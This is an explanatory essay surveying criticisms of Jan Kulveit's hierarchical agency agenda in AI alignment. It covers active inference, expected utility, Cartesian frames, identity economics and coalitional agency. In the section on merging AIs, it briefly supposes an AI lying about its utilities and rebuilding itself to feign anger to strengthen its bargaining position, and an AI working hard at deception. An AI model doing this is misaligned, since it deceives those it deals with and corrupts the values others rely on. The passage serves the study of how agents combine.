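# Criticisms of Jan Kulveit's hierarchical agency agenda, and the replies

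## What Kulveit proposed, and the doubts about active inference

Hierarchical agency is a topic in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. It concerns agents made up of other agents, such as a firm and its employees, a state and its citizens or, more contentiously, a human mind and its competing drives. The name comes from Jan Kulveit, who leads a small research group in Prague and thinks that alignment lacks a mathematical theory of such systems. Game theory describes how agents on the same level deal with one another, and Kulveit wants a comparably powerful theory of how a whole relates to its parts.

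Kulveit's group, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, announced the project in 2022 as a search for a "vertical game theory". The fullest statement is *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation Kulveit posted on a forum in November 2024, in which he explains the idea to the AI model Claude. Critics have replied mostly in forum comments, and one of them questioned Kulveit at length on a podcast.

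### The proposal

Kulveit bases his definition of an agent on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett called the last of these the intentional stance. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit said that by "agent" he means a system whose description in the intentional stance is short and efficient. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" takes six words, while a physical description of the same event would be very long.

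A hierarchical system is one where the stance is useful on at least two levels. The composite agent is called the superagent, and its members are subagents. An ant colony probably qualifies and a crowd in a shopping mall probably doesn't, though Kulveit admits he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real superagent from agents who merely share a space. The terms don't indicate how powerful an agent is. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, is a superagent with little power.

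Kulveit sets three requirements for a theory. Its objects must be of the same type at every level, so that a group of agents is itself an agent and the same mathematics applies one level up. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a "contract" fails this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. The theory must also be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels. Finally, its objects must represent intentions, meaning beliefs and goals as well as available actions.

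The usual word for the same-type property is "scale-free". Richard Ngo, whose own proposal of coalitional agency is closely related, pointed out in a comment under Kulveit's post that "hierarchical" means something different. A theory with three layers doing three different things is hierarchical but not scale-free. Kulveit asks for the stronger property, so "hierarchical" is a slightly weak description of his agenda.

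Two examples show what Kulveit has in mind. A company may want its employees to be more loyal, which is a goal of the whole about the state of mind of its parts. In a cult, the members say they approve of what they are doing, and their utility functions, which score outcomes by how much a person wants them, agree with what the cult wants. Yet the members seem to have lost some of their agency to the cult, and Kulveit wants mathematics that can represent that loss.

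Kulveit models his proposal on the invention of game theory. Before John von Neumann and Thomas Schelling, people knew a good deal about threats and cooperation, but the knowledge was scattered across military manuals, gambling and board games, and few would have guessed that it had a common mathematical form. Kulveit suspects that knowledge about wholes and parts is in a similar state today. His "Holy grail" is a formalism that could define what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents. A person can deal with conflicting desires by suppressing most of them, or by finding an arrangement in which each desire is better satisfied as part of the whole. An AI system that has learned conflicting goals, or that serves a person who has them, faces a similar choice, and Kulveit wants someone to specify what a fair resolution is before the system settles on one.

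### How active inference works

Kulveit prefers to start from active inference, a theory that Karl Friston and others developed in neuroscience. It builds on the view that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver, and only the error travels back. This reverses the older view, in which light strikes the retina and the brain turns the signal, layer by layer, into something abstract. Kulveit regards the newer view as fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists. Active inference adds the claim that the same machinery produces action, which he grants is more disputed.

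He explained it to Filan using the example of a cup of tea. A woman predicts that in a few seconds she will be holding the cup. Her hand is empty, so there is a prediction error. She can remove it by revising the prediction or by picking up the cup, which makes the world match the prediction. To move her arm, her brain infers what her muscles are most likely to be doing now, given that the cup will be in her hand. The upper layers of the brain supply a coarse answer, and the lower layers fill in the detail, down to the muscle fibres.

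de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives the quantity that such an agent minimises, the variational free energy. Leaving the agent's own actions out of the notation, it is

F = KL[q(x) ‖ p(x | y)] − log p(y)

Here y stands for what the agent observes, x for the hidden causes, q for its current belief about those causes and p for its model of the world. The first term measures how far q is from the belief that exact Bayesian reasoning would give. The second is the surprise of the observation. Perception shrinks the first term by changing q, while action can shrink the second by changing y.

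Nothing so far explains why anyone would want tea. Kulveit concedes that an agent of this kind would, by default, mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. Friston's school explains wants with "fixed priors", predictions that no evidence can revise. Evolution has fixed a prediction of normal body temperature, so a person who is getting cold cannot simply learn to expect being cold, and the prediction error persists until she acts to get warm. Over her lifetime she also learns that she usually wears a jacket in chilly weather, and that belief then works as a goal. Kulveit dislikes the term "fixed prior" because a prior is normally something one updates.

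Active inference has a clear appeal for a theory of wholes and parts. Kulveit likes that it tries to express everything as one type, "roughly 'beliefs'", and that in the versions closest to neuroscience, predictions and control flow both up and down between levels. In a comment under the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group's announcement, he went further and equated the agent-like parts of a mind with Friston's fixed priors, which would make a subagent a prediction that resists revision.

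### Beliefs, desires and a picture of a cup

Filan doubted that predictions could serve as both beliefs and desires. Philosophers have long distinguished the two by their direction of fit: a belief should change to match the world, while a desire calls for changing the world to match it. If both are predictions, it is unclear how the agent knows whether to change the prediction or the world. Filan gave the example of a photograph, placed next to the real cup, that shows the woman's hand holding it. She could reduce her prediction error by looking at the photograph without getting any tea.

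Kulveit first answered that brains are not so easily fooled, because a static photograph does not fit the rest of a person's model of the world. A good enough illusion can fool them, though. In the rubber hand experiments, an assistant strokes a visible fake hand in time with the subject's own hidden one, and people begin to treat the fake hand as theirs. As Filan pointed out, this doesn't answer his objection. He was asking why errors at the eye and errors at the muscle have such different effects.

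Kulveit then gave a better answer, which placed the difference between perception and action at the boundary of the body. In his example, muscles that could not contract and only registered their own position would be sense organs like any other. If they then contracted slightly whenever the predicted tension was 0.75 and the actual tension 0.6, they would begin to act as well as sense, without any change deep in the brain. Filan accepted that this could work. Kulveit added that the theory predicts a good deal of wishful thinking, since a brain built this way would have trouble distinguishing what it hopes for from what it expects.

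This reply works fairly well for bodies but less well for companies, where it is much harder to say which parts sense and which parts act. A company that "predicts" loyal employees can treat them better, or it can commission a flattering staff survey, which would play the same role as Filan's photograph. A theory of superagents would need to explain why treating employees better is the right response.

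Other critics think active inference should not build preferences into beliefs. *The utilitarian brain*, a comment in the journal *Cortex*, recommends limiting the scope of the free energy principle, the broader thesis behind active inference. It proposes a framework with two factors, information and reward, whose contributions experimenters can compare. If that is right, Kulveit loses his main reason for liking active inference, which was that it represents both beliefs and preferences with one type of object.

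Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on the brain, has a more practical complaint. He finds ordinary intuitions about feedback signals fruitful for thinking about simple control systems, but finds it "utterly unhelpful" to treat those systems as active inference systems. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* argues that control theory is a very incomplete guide to brains and neural networks, which, unlike engineered devices, nobody designed part by part. Even if that is right, it is not evidence that active inference does better.

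Kulveit treats the theory as unfinished. He told Filan that it resembles physics in the 1920s, when it was unclear which formulations of quantum mechanics were equivalent, and he wondered whether Friston's ambition to cover all living things goes too far. Researchers are still working out the theory's foundations. Active inference agents choose plans by their expected free energy, a forward-looking version of the quantity above. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) note that the intuitive plausibility of its several formulations can serve as its justification, and they set out to derive those formulations from a single definition.

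### Is it expected utility in another notation?

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, has argued that an active inference model, once specified in detail, is formally equivalent to expected utility maximisation, which means choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted value. If Gillen is right, Kulveit's approach is a roundabout way of reaching the standard theory.

The algebra is short, at least when the agent can see the state of the world. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, writes the expected free energy of an action as the gap between the states it would probably bring about and a distribution of preferred states. This splits into two terms:

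G(a) = −H[P(s | a)] − E[log P(s | C)]

H is the entropy, or spread, of the resulting states, and P(s | C) encodes the preferences. Active inference modellers often build P(s | C) by exponentiating rewards and normalising. Its logarithm is then the reward minus a constant, so minimising G means maximising expected reward plus H, which acts as a bonus for keeping options open.

Kuhn shows that an expected utility maximiser with a limit on how much it can deliberate behaves exactly like an active inference agent in such fully observed problems. When the agent sees only clues about the state, the two objectives share an information-seeking term but differ by an entropy term. The two agents can also treat risk differently. Suppose a paraglider can try for a 1 km mountain with a 60% chance of success or a 1.5 km mountain with a 40% chance, and falls into a chasm on failure. The expected heights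 and the entropies are equal, so the active inference agent is indifferent, while a cautious utility maximiser chooses the lower mountain. To get the same caution, the active inference modeller has to allow utility functions that vary from agent to agent, which Kuhn thinks is hard to reconcile with the theory's physical foundations.

So Gillen's claim is close to right, under certain conditions, and Kulveit had already conceded much of it. He told Filan that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise reward, is so general that one can read the equations of active inference as a version of it with extra terms for information. He called his liking for active inference "maybe personal aesthetic preference", though he also gave one substantive reason, that reinforcement learning explains little about the phase in which language models learn to predict text and receive no reward.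 *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* shows that the translation works in practice by recasting expected free energy in a form that the ordinary tools of reinforcement learning theory can analyse.

Even if two formulations are equivalent for every single agent, one can be much easier to extend to several levels of agency. But equivalence would be a problem for the cult example. Kulveit's complaint was that the members' utility functions already agree with the cult's, so nothing looks wrong. If fixed priors are equivalent to utilities, a thorough convert's fixed priors also agree with the cult's. Rewriting desires as beliefs therefore does not, by itself, show who has lost agency to whom.

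### Conflict within, and groups as agents

Ngo objects that active inference cannot yet model strategic conflict between goals inside one agent. Conflict is strategic when each side acts on what it expects the other to do. For instance, a person's wish to finish a report might lead her to keep good tea out of the house, because she knows that her wish for tea would distract her at four o'clock. It is odd to describe this conflict as minimising a shared prediction error.

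Some researchers are trying to add strategic interaction to active inference. In *Free-energy equilibria* (2024), Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, including Kulveit, worked toward a theory of how agents of limited rationality interact. *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026) lets each agent minimise its own free energy in a game with the others. It then scores every coalition by its Harsanyi dividend, the part of its joint effect that no smaller grouping explains. A positive dividend indicates cooperation and a negative one antagonism. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) uses the same framework. This work makes progress on conflict between separate agents, but Ngo asked about goals within a single agent. Defining a free energy over coalitions also does not obviously make a coalition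 an agent with beliefs of its own.

Can a group of active inference agents be one active inference agent? That is the scale-free property Kulveit wants, and here the literature has something definite to offer. The key notion is the Markov blanket, the set of states through which a system and its surroundings affect each other. de Vries states three conditions under which coupled agents share a blanket and count as a single agent at the higher level:

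- Members influence one another only through their blankets, never by a direct link between their internal states.
- Each member's own inference runs faster than the exchanges between members, so that the fast fluctuations average out.
- The ensemble settles into a steady state whose statistics do not change over time.

A start-up that doubles its staff every year would struggle to meet the last of these conditions, but Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) point out in *As One and Many* that newer formulations of the free energy principle do not require it.

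There are few worked examples. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (Heins et al., 2022) proved that a collective of specially designed agents performs a kind of inference at the group level. It also found the result "very fragile", because simple changes to the agents or their interactions break it. This gives some support to a warning from a commenter under Kulveit's post, who drew on physics to caution against a framework in which agents and subagents obey the same rules, since symmetries often fail between small and large scales.

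Waade and colleagues simulated agents behind a fixed group boundary and gave the group a gambling task with three options. They fitted an active inference model to the group's choices, much as a psychologist fits a model to a patient's. They used the same model structure for the members and the group, and the relation between the two levels was not trivial even in this simple setting. This is the closest thing to a working implementation of Kulveit's first requirement, but the researchers drew the boundary and chose the common structure themselves.

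Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, simulated schools of 4 to 256 fish that prefer dark water. Each fish slows down in the dark and responds to its neighbours. No fish estimates which way the darkness lies, but the school still finds it. Heins showed that one can treat the differences in speed as evidence and write down a belief for the whole school. When he shuffled the speeds among nearby fish, the accuracy of the estimated direction fell to near zero, so the estimate does depend on that evidence. However, the description fits less well as the school grows. Agreement with the true direction at the school's centre was 0.97 (out of 1) for 64 fish and 0.54 for 256. Squared errors should on average equal the stated variance, but at 128 fish they were about three times as large, so the belief attributed to the school was far too confident. Kulveit also needs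 both the superagent and its subagents to make inferences, and the fish in this model make none.

The example of the loyal employees raises a harder problem. In de Vries's construction, the group's beliefs are about what lies outside its boundary, while everything that passes between members becomes part of its interior. A company that wants loyal employees has a goal about its own interior, and the construction has no obvious place for such a goal. Redrawing the boundary around the management would make the staff part of the environment, but then they would no longer be parts of the agent. *Social Reality Construction via Active Inference* (2026) models influence in both directions between individuals and the representations their society shares, but those representations are not an agent with goals of its own.

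### The agenda without active inference

Most of the agenda would still stand if Kulveit dropped active inference. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group stated the problem in 2022 without it, and the three requirements do not mention it. In the 2024 post, Kulveit listed public choice, the economic study of collective decisions, as the clearly related field and active inference as the less obvious one. He told Filan only that mathematics "adjacent to, or broadly based on" active inference looked like a more hopeful place to start than the alternatives, and that "I would not claim we are there yet".

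Losing active inference would weaken the application to minds most. Firms and states can count as superagents without a theory of the brain, but the picture of a person as a coalition of stubborn predictions comes directly from Friston. One commenter under Kulveit's post already thinks that a human mind is a poor example of a composite of agents, and that seeing it as one is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Without active inference, Kulveit would need another way to answer this objection.

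He would also need another candidate for the formalism. In a comment on the same post, one reader, apparently the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, sketched a small one that uses only expected utility. In this sketch, a decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and utilities makes it the uniquely best choice, and the same test applies to a group of agents taken together. Two players who each flip a coin in a guessing game can both have intent, because each may think that the other would exploit a predictable move. The pair taken together has no intent, because without an opponent to outguess, no utility function makes flipping coins uniquely best. The sketch treats individuals and groups alike, as the first requirement demands. The reader calls it extremely simplistic, and it does not yet provide a way to express that a group wants its members to change.

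## Whether game theory, social choice and organisational economics already suffice

If a sketch built only from expected utility can treat individuals and groups alike, existing theory may already contain most of what Kulveit wants. Game theorists know a great deal about how selfish players cooperate, and economists have long studied how firms get people to work for them. Two commenters on Kulveit's 2024 post made parts of this objection, but nobody there made it in full.

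One reader asked whether a theory of hierarchical agency would also cover mechanisms that enforce cooperation, such as police, immune systems and social norms. A commenter answered that most of them rest on two principles: the players meet repeatedly, and someone can credibly punish defectors. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each does better by defecting. But if they play indefinitely and each responds to a defection by always defecting afterwards, a defector gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation then holds as long as both value the next round at least half as much as the present one.

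The folk theorems, which the commenter cited, extend this result. Roughly, if players are patient enough, almost any outcome can be stable, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold her to. The commenter did not claim that these theorems make Kulveit's theory unnecessary, and they would be a poor replacement for it. Because they allow almost any outcome, they can't be used to distinguish a happy family from a cult. They also take the players' wishes as fixed, so they don't cover the way a cult changes what its members want.

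Another commenter argued that people understand economies, states and minds by combining several tools that each cover a part, and worried that the culture of AI alignment leads its most serious researchers to focus too much on mathematics. Kulveit replied that a mathematical theory would help people specify how an AI system's values should change, in a way that still works as the system becomes more intelligent. He compared two objectives a developer could train on, a formula for the difference between two probability distributions and an English instruction to make what the model reads "less surprising and unexpected". The model's grasp of the word "surprising" probably would not survive heavy training, while the formula would keep its meaning. This is a good reason to want mathematics, but not yet a reason to want one theory for every level.

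A reader of Ngo's proposal gave a reason to expect different tools at different levels. The parts of a body live or die together, so evolution has pushed them to cooperate, whereas the members of a community also compete. Ngo takes the opposite view in a comment in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, where he describes the principles of agency as scale-free and infers that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve alignment research. *A Phylogeny of Agents*, a forum essay, accepts the variety of tools and studies it. Its example is a firm run entirely by AIs, which can be described as a market, a predictive system or a utility maximiser. The firm may be aligned under one description and misaligned under another, so anyone deciding whether to switch it on would still want to know which description to trust.

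### Kulveit's verdicts

In the interview with Filan, Kulveit said that game theory works well only between agents on the same level. He said that social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, does connect two levels, but covers only "the arrow up", from individuals to the group, and typically ends in a contract or something similar. It is also hard to use the theory to describe a corporation wanting its employees to be more loyal.

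This is a little unfair to social choice. In Kenneth Arrow's framework, each voter ranks the options and the voting rule must return a ranking too, so the input and the output have the same type. Arrow proved that no rule can always do this while meeting a few reasonable-looking conditions, so the group ranking may fail to exist, but its type is not the problem. Still, a ranking is only part of an agent, since it contains no beliefs or actions.

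Kulveit thinks better of markets, where influence runs both ways: traders' bets set the prices, and the prices determine what traders gain or lose. Filan mentioned two models of a single mind that work like this. In logical induction, simple traders bet on whether mathematical statements are true. In bounded rational inductive agents, tiny agents bid for control of the next action and collect the reward it brings. Kulveit objects that bids and prices are too narrow a channel. Traders with little computing power can lose out to stronger ones, and a few deals made outside the market change how it behaves. He would also like to describe people who sabotage themselves. Filan pointed out that the second model partly deals with the problem of weak traders by giving every agent a regular income, so an unlucky one can always bid again. But he agreed that bids leave out how people in a company also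 talk to and advise one another.

Cartesian frames come closest to meeting the same-type requirement. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, represent an agent as a table. The rows are the agent's possible acts, the columns are the possible states of its environment, and each cell holds the world that results. Now take a team of two. If x and y are the acts of its members and z is the state of the environment, then the same function f(x, y, z) gives two tables:

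- **The team:** the rows are the pairs (x, y) and the columns are z.
- **The first member:** the rows are x and the columns are the pairs (y, z).

The member's table treats her colleague as part of the environment. Team and member are the same kind of object, and one can repeat the step for a division, a department and a clerk. An agent that gives up some of its options is also a subagent of its former self. For example, a driver who commits never to take the country road is a subagent of the driver who could still take it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent relation combines these two operations, joining a team and giving up options. Giving up options partly describes what happens in the cult, because a recruit who hands over her savings and passport has fewer options than before.

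Kulveit objects that the tables contain acts but no goals. Garrabrant and colleagues largely agree, listing probability and utility as things still to add. They expect utility to be the easier of the two, and in one of their examples the cells already record how much a driver likes each outcome. They also ask how far a superagent can succeed when its subagents' values differ from its own, which is close to Kulveit's question. Kulveit told Filan he had hoped someone would develop the framework in this direction, but that this did not seem to have happened.

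Compositional game theory, which Jules Hedges and others developed using category theory, also meets the same-type requirement. Its basic object is an open game, a fragment of a game that combines with other fragments, in sequence or side by side, to form another open game. Each fragment has a set of strategies and a rule that selects the best responses in a given context. In the basic construction, a combined strategy is a best response when each component is one. The combination therefore has no goal of its own, only the condition that no player wants to deviate. Open games are the same type at every level, but that type is a piece of a game, and Kulveit needs it to be an agent. In Kulveit's post, Claude raised a similar doubt about category theory in general, asking whether it abstracts away too much of the intentional content.

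### A firm that wants loyal employees

Economists have a direct model of the loyalty example. Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, begin with the military academy at West Point, where new cadets lose their hair, put on uniforms and repeat a salute until they get it exactly right. The academy is trying to change what cadets want, so that they will feel bad if they fall short of the ideal of an officer. In the model, a worker's utility is

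U = ln y − e + I_c − t_c |e*(c) − e|

Here y is her income and e is her effort. Her category c is insider if she identifies with the firm and outsider if she does not. I_c is what she gains from belonging to that category, e*(c) is the effort its members consider ideal, and t_c is how much deviating from that ideal hurts her. The ideal is high effort for insiders and low effort for outsiders.

The firm cannot see effort, only whether revenue is high or low, so it pays more when revenue is high. Suppose that working hard raises the probability of high revenue by Δp and costs the worker Δe. She will work hard if

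Δp (ln w_high − ln w_low) ≥ (1 − t) Δe, for an insider, or

Δp (ln w_high − ln w_low) ≥ (1 + t) Δe, for an outsider.

If Δp, Δe and t are all 0.5, the firm must pay an outsider about 4.5 times as much when revenue is high as when it is low, but an insider only 1.6 times as much. Because workers in the model dislike risk, the smaller gap lets the firm pay insiders less on average. If these savings exceed the cost of an induction programme, a profit-maximising firm will pay to turn outsiders into insiders. Akerlof and Kranton expect this especially where effort is hard to observe and critical to the outcome, as in battle.

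So existing mathematics can express a company's wish for more loyal employees and derive it from the company's other goals. The model represents intentions on both sides and lets the firm change its workers' utility functions, which is a good part of what Kulveit asked for. However, it only weakly meets the same-type requirement. Firm and worker both maximise something, but the modelled firm is not made up of its workers, and its profit function would stay the same if it replaced them all. Kulveit could fairly reply that this is a game between two agents on one level, even though one is called a firm.

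The model also does not resolve the puzzle of the cult. A contract must give the worker at least as much utility as she could get elsewhere, but after the induction the model measures this with her new utility function. She may accept lower pay and be content, and the model does not distinguish a firm that has exploited her from one that has given her work she loves.

In *Identity, Supervision, and Work Groups*, Akerlof and Kranton add the work group as a level between the worker and the firm. Unmonitored workers are less hostile to the firm, but they may come to identify with their work group, whose norms restrict output. Lax supervision can still be profitable, because the firm may pay less for effort from such a group than from workers who see themselves as its opponents. Kulveit wants to describe this kind of conflict between levels. However, the work group has norms but no beliefs or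 plans of its own, so it is not an agent in his sense.

### Groups with beliefs of their own

Philosophers have gone further and treated the group itself as an agent. List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, use social choice theory to argue that corporate agents exist over and above their members. A small example shows why a group needs views of its own. Three directors agree to buy a rival if, and only if, demand is growing and the price is fair. One director believes both things, one believes only that demand is growing, and one believes only that the price is fair. A majority therefore accepts each condition, but a majority also opposes the purchase. If the board adopts the majority view on every question, its opinions are inconsistent.

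The board can avoid this by voting only on the two premises and drawing the conclusion itself. It then holds that it should buy the rival, although two of the three directors disagree. This gives the board a set of beliefs that can guide action, and it holds them in the same sense as a director does. The theory therefore does better than Kulveit's remark about contracts suggests at meeting the same-type requirement and the requirement to represent intentions. It is weaker on expressiveness. It covers how an organisation forms its judgements and what keeps its members acting on them, but it has no worked-out mathematics for a board that wants to change its directors' minds.

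### Merging Alice and Bob

Ngo's coalitional agency starts from the related question of what an agent formed from several expected utility maximisers would look like. The standard answer comes from a theorem by John Harsanyi. Under fairly natural assumptions, if the merged agent also maximises expected utility, its utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Ngo thinks this answer is too rigid, and uses an example in which Alice and Bob each value cake linearly, so that a second slice is as good as the first. If Alice gets a share a of a cake and Bob gets the rest, the merged agent maximises

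w_A a + w_B (1 − a) = w_B + (w_A − w_B) a

Whichever of Alice and Bob has the larger weight gets the whole cake. With equal weights the agent doesn't care who gets it, so even a tiny incentive could make it take everything from one of them. They could toss a coin, but an expected utility maximiser cannot prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, and whoever loses has a reason to back out. Ngo notes that Garrabrant rejects the axiom responsible for this, arguing that rational agents should be able to agree in advance to lock in values such as fairness.

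Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Ngo had not taken linear preferences seriously. Someone who values cake linearly will gladly swap a guaranteed amount of cake for slightly more than twice as much in half of all cases and none in the rest. Suppose two such people share a budget of 12, and a cake costs 1 to provide for one of them and 2 for the other, with each equally likely to be the cheaper one. If they split the budget evenly, the cheaper one gets 6 cakes and the other gets 3, so each can expect 4.5. A merged agent that weights them equally spends the whole budget on whoever is cheaper, so each can expect 6. The indifference that worried Ngo makes this trade possible. Greenblatt added that if the benefit of each extra cake declines, a weighted sum still produces a sensible split. He had more sympathy for other objections to merging, such as imperfect information.

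The commenter cousin_it argued more generally that every efficient merger of two AIs maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The AIs should choose an efficient merger, meaning one where neither can be made better off without hurting the other, since otherwise both would prefer a different merger. If every achievable pair of expected utilities is plotted as a point, the points form a region without dents, because the AIs can randomise. At any efficient point, a straight line can touch this region without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the weights. The weights determine a single outcome where the boundary is curved, but on a flat stretch, as in the cake example, every point has the same weighted sum. In that case, cousin_it has the AIs toss a weighted coin once to decide which maximiser to become. He expects curved boundaries for agents with realistic preferences.

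Ngo accepted Greenblatt's points, but said that the approach fails quickly once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. In his answer to cousin_it, he compared a merger to a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions, they will sometimes act inconsistently. It would be more efficient for one spouse to decide everything and give due weight to the other's wishes, but the other would have little reason to trust this arrangement, because the spouse in charge has no incentive to keep to it. Couples and democracies therefore accept some inefficiency so that each party keeps some power. The agents also have to learn each other's utilities by asking, and either may lie.

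Another commenter, crediting Tim Freeman, suggested a way around the trust problem. Two AIs could jointly supervise the construction of a successor, check that it runs the agreed code, and then hand their resources over to it. Ngo replied that this works only if the code contains an explicit utility function, which an uninterpretable neural network does not. He added that even then, an AI could claim to get very angry without cake, then rebuild itself to make the claim true and improve its bargaining position. The commenter answered that a superintelligent AI could probably work out the other AI's original goals from how it was trained. Ngo doubted this because an equally intelligent opponent can put as much effort into deception as the first AI puts into detecting it.

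### Procedures, listening and companies

Ngo's alternative is to bind the members with procedures that each has reason to follow. The model is the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. Inside a mind, he suggests, prediction markets could combine beliefs, auctions could choose between plans, and votes could settle which values to judge the plans by. Ngo acknowledges that the decision procedure itself has no beliefs or goals, though the coalition's members may have them, and he hopes that more complex procedures will supply them. Until they do, coalitional agency has the fault that Kulveit found in social choice, which is that it combines agents into something that is not an agent.

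Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a computer science PhD student, likes the general idea but rejects Ngo's definition of a coalition as an incentive-compatible procedure, one in which nobody gains by misreporting. Any procedure in which people act strategically can be turned into one that collects their true wishes and applies their strategies for them. Nobody then gains by lying, and the outcome is the same. Because of this result, called the revelation principle, incentive compatibility alone does not distinguish any special class of coalitions. Sudhir also thinks Ngo confuses outcomes with mechanisms. A weighted sum of utilities describes the result of a good merger, and nobody proposes to reach it simply by asking people for their utilities. An ideal market can reach such a result while every trader pursues his own interests.

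This is a strong objection to the definition, but it does not answer the worry about reneging. The revelation principle assumes that whoever runs the procedure will stick to it, which is exactly what Ngo's spouse doubts. Sudhir thinks the real limitation is that the standard theory covers how to combine perfect maximisers but offers little on agents with limited rationality. He suggests treating a limited agent as a market with transaction costs. A coalition that adds no new transaction costs would then be as much an agent as its parts.

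Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, questioned whether a composite agent needs to be built as a coalition at all. A single agent could choose to listen to others and act as their coalition would endorse. By listening he means committing to use the result of someone else's reasoning before knowing it, and then using it. Ngo answered that by the same argument economics would not need the idea of a company, because individuals could make separate contracts with one another. In practice, he said, it is much easier to discuss a company's HR policy than thousands of promises between colleagues, and some effects, such as political battles over the policy, are hard to see one person at a time. Nesov replied that individual agency may already contain what Ngo hopes to get from coalitions, though he called this mostly an intuition and did not dispute that companies are a useful idea.

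Ngo's comparison shows that groups are a useful unit of analysis, which Nesov can accept, but not that they need a new theory. Economists since Ronald Coase have explained companies as a way to avoid the cost of making many separate contracts, and that explanation starts from individuals. However, Nesov's proposal relies on an agent that keeps its commitment to listen, so it also faces the problem of the trustworthy dictator.

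### Which assumptions decide the matter

If agents have explicit utility functions, can verify each other's, and can bind their successor, cousin_it is right that ordinary utility theory covers mergers. Some real cases come fairly close. Ngo himself observed that companies, which more or less maximise shareholder value, merge by acquisition, and that royal marriages could unite countries because they reduced each country's tangled interests to those of one family. He thinks it matters most whether an agent's goals are simple enough for others to read. One commenter feared that the need for readable goals would push humans, and AIs aligned with them, to simplify their goals to join a winning coalition before they properly understood what they wanted.

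If agents can lie or renege, a weighted sum is no longer a sufficient guide. That counts against cousin_it's argument, but much less against the broader view that existing theory suffices, because economists have studied lying and broken promises for decades, and Ngo's proposal relies on tools from economics such as markets, auctions and votes.

Kulveit's case is strongest where members' wishes change. Everyone in the merger dispute takes the members' utilities as given, except in Ngo's example of an AI that makes itself angry about cake. Akerlof and Kranton let utilities change, but their firm has a goal that does not come from its workers. None of these theories fully accounts for a workers' cooperative whose members vote for a West Point-style induction. The members' wishes would determine the policy, which would then change the wishes they bring to the next vote.

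## Whether the agenda is too vague to yield results

A theory that could describe such a cooperative would be worth having, but several critics doubt that minds and groups are made of agents in any sense precise enough to describe mathematically. Ngo partly concedes this about his own proposal. He said it would need much more mathematical structure to become a meaningful theory of agency, and he has since helped to develop some of that structure.

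### Are minds made of agents?

The commenter who thought alignment research too mathematical also asked Kulveit whether he expected the first general AI to be a system of subagents. Kulveit said he expects it to be composite in much the way a single human mind is. The commenter, who finds the mind a poor example of a composite, added that the idea has been familiar since the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and is of little use. They expect early general AI to be a foundation model with added components, none of them much like an agent. The commenter granted that Kulveit might still find something useful, but thought the direction inefficient.

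Neither of them offered much evidence. Kulveit's definition suggests what evidence would count, since he asks whether describing the parts in terms of beliefs and desires makes them easier to predict. A smoker who throws away her cigarettes at night and buys more in the morning can be described as two agents in conflict or as one agent whose preferences depend on the time of day, and it is not obvious which description predicts her behavior better. There is less to dispute about firms and states, because their parts are people.

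Another commenter questioned whether wholes and parts are agents to the same degree. People are fairly agent-like, while mobs, companies and countries are somewhat less so, so a theory may need a spectrum of agency. The commenter also pointed out that game theory often takes the set of players as fixed, whereas real groups form and dissolve all the time.

Cole Wyeth made the most detailed case against seeing agents as coalitions. He was answering remarks Ngo made at a conference, and had to reconstruct Ngo's position because, as far as he knew, the remarks were not in writing. He argued that if every agent consists of cooperating subagents, then agents are infinitely divisible, and without a base case the definition might also apply to a lump of material made of "cooperating" molecules. Some useful agents also have no subagents, such as a basic chess engine, which searches through possible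 moves and scores the positions with a fixed formula, without any internal negotiation.

Wyeth accepts that agents may usefully contain subagents at some level, but claims that selection, whether by evolution or by training, turns them into mere parts. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms with specialised jobs, but it works so well as a whole that its composition no longer matters to an observer, and people easily mistake it for a single jellyfish. Wyeth expects the subagents of any highly optimised agent to become mere parts in the same way, and he noted that the best machine learning systems don't look much like coalitions.

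Ngo agrees that the division into subagents stops somewhere. He puts subagents with very simple tasks at the bottom, such as picking up a cup within the next second, and is open to calling them utility maximisers of limited scope. He thinks an agent higher up needs parts that understand the world in different terms. If one part devises a clever and convoluted plan, another should be able to object that such plans tend to fail, even if it cannot criticise the plan in the plan's own terms. Ngo accepts that coalitions resemble AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, in the limit of optimality, but he places that limit well beyond what he would call superintelligence.

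Wyeth later partly changed his mind. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that an agent's set of hypotheses includes the truth, and he had come to doubt that this is ever possible for an agent inside our universe. He now sees Bayesian learning as one principled way to combine expert advice, and suspects that it may not be the best foundation for a theory of agents. That brings him a little closer to Ngo, though he remains unconvinced that coalitional agency is the right direction.

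Kulveit needs only some systems to have agents on two levels, so the base-case objection does not apply to him. The man o' war is a bigger problem for him. If integration makes it pointless to ascribe desires to the parts, the system stops being hierarchical by his own definition, and the theory no longer applies to the systems that optimisation has shaped most. But he thinks the members of a cult undergo this same change from agent to mere part. A theory that let us detect this change and measure how far it had gone would be useful even if Wyeth is right about where it ends.

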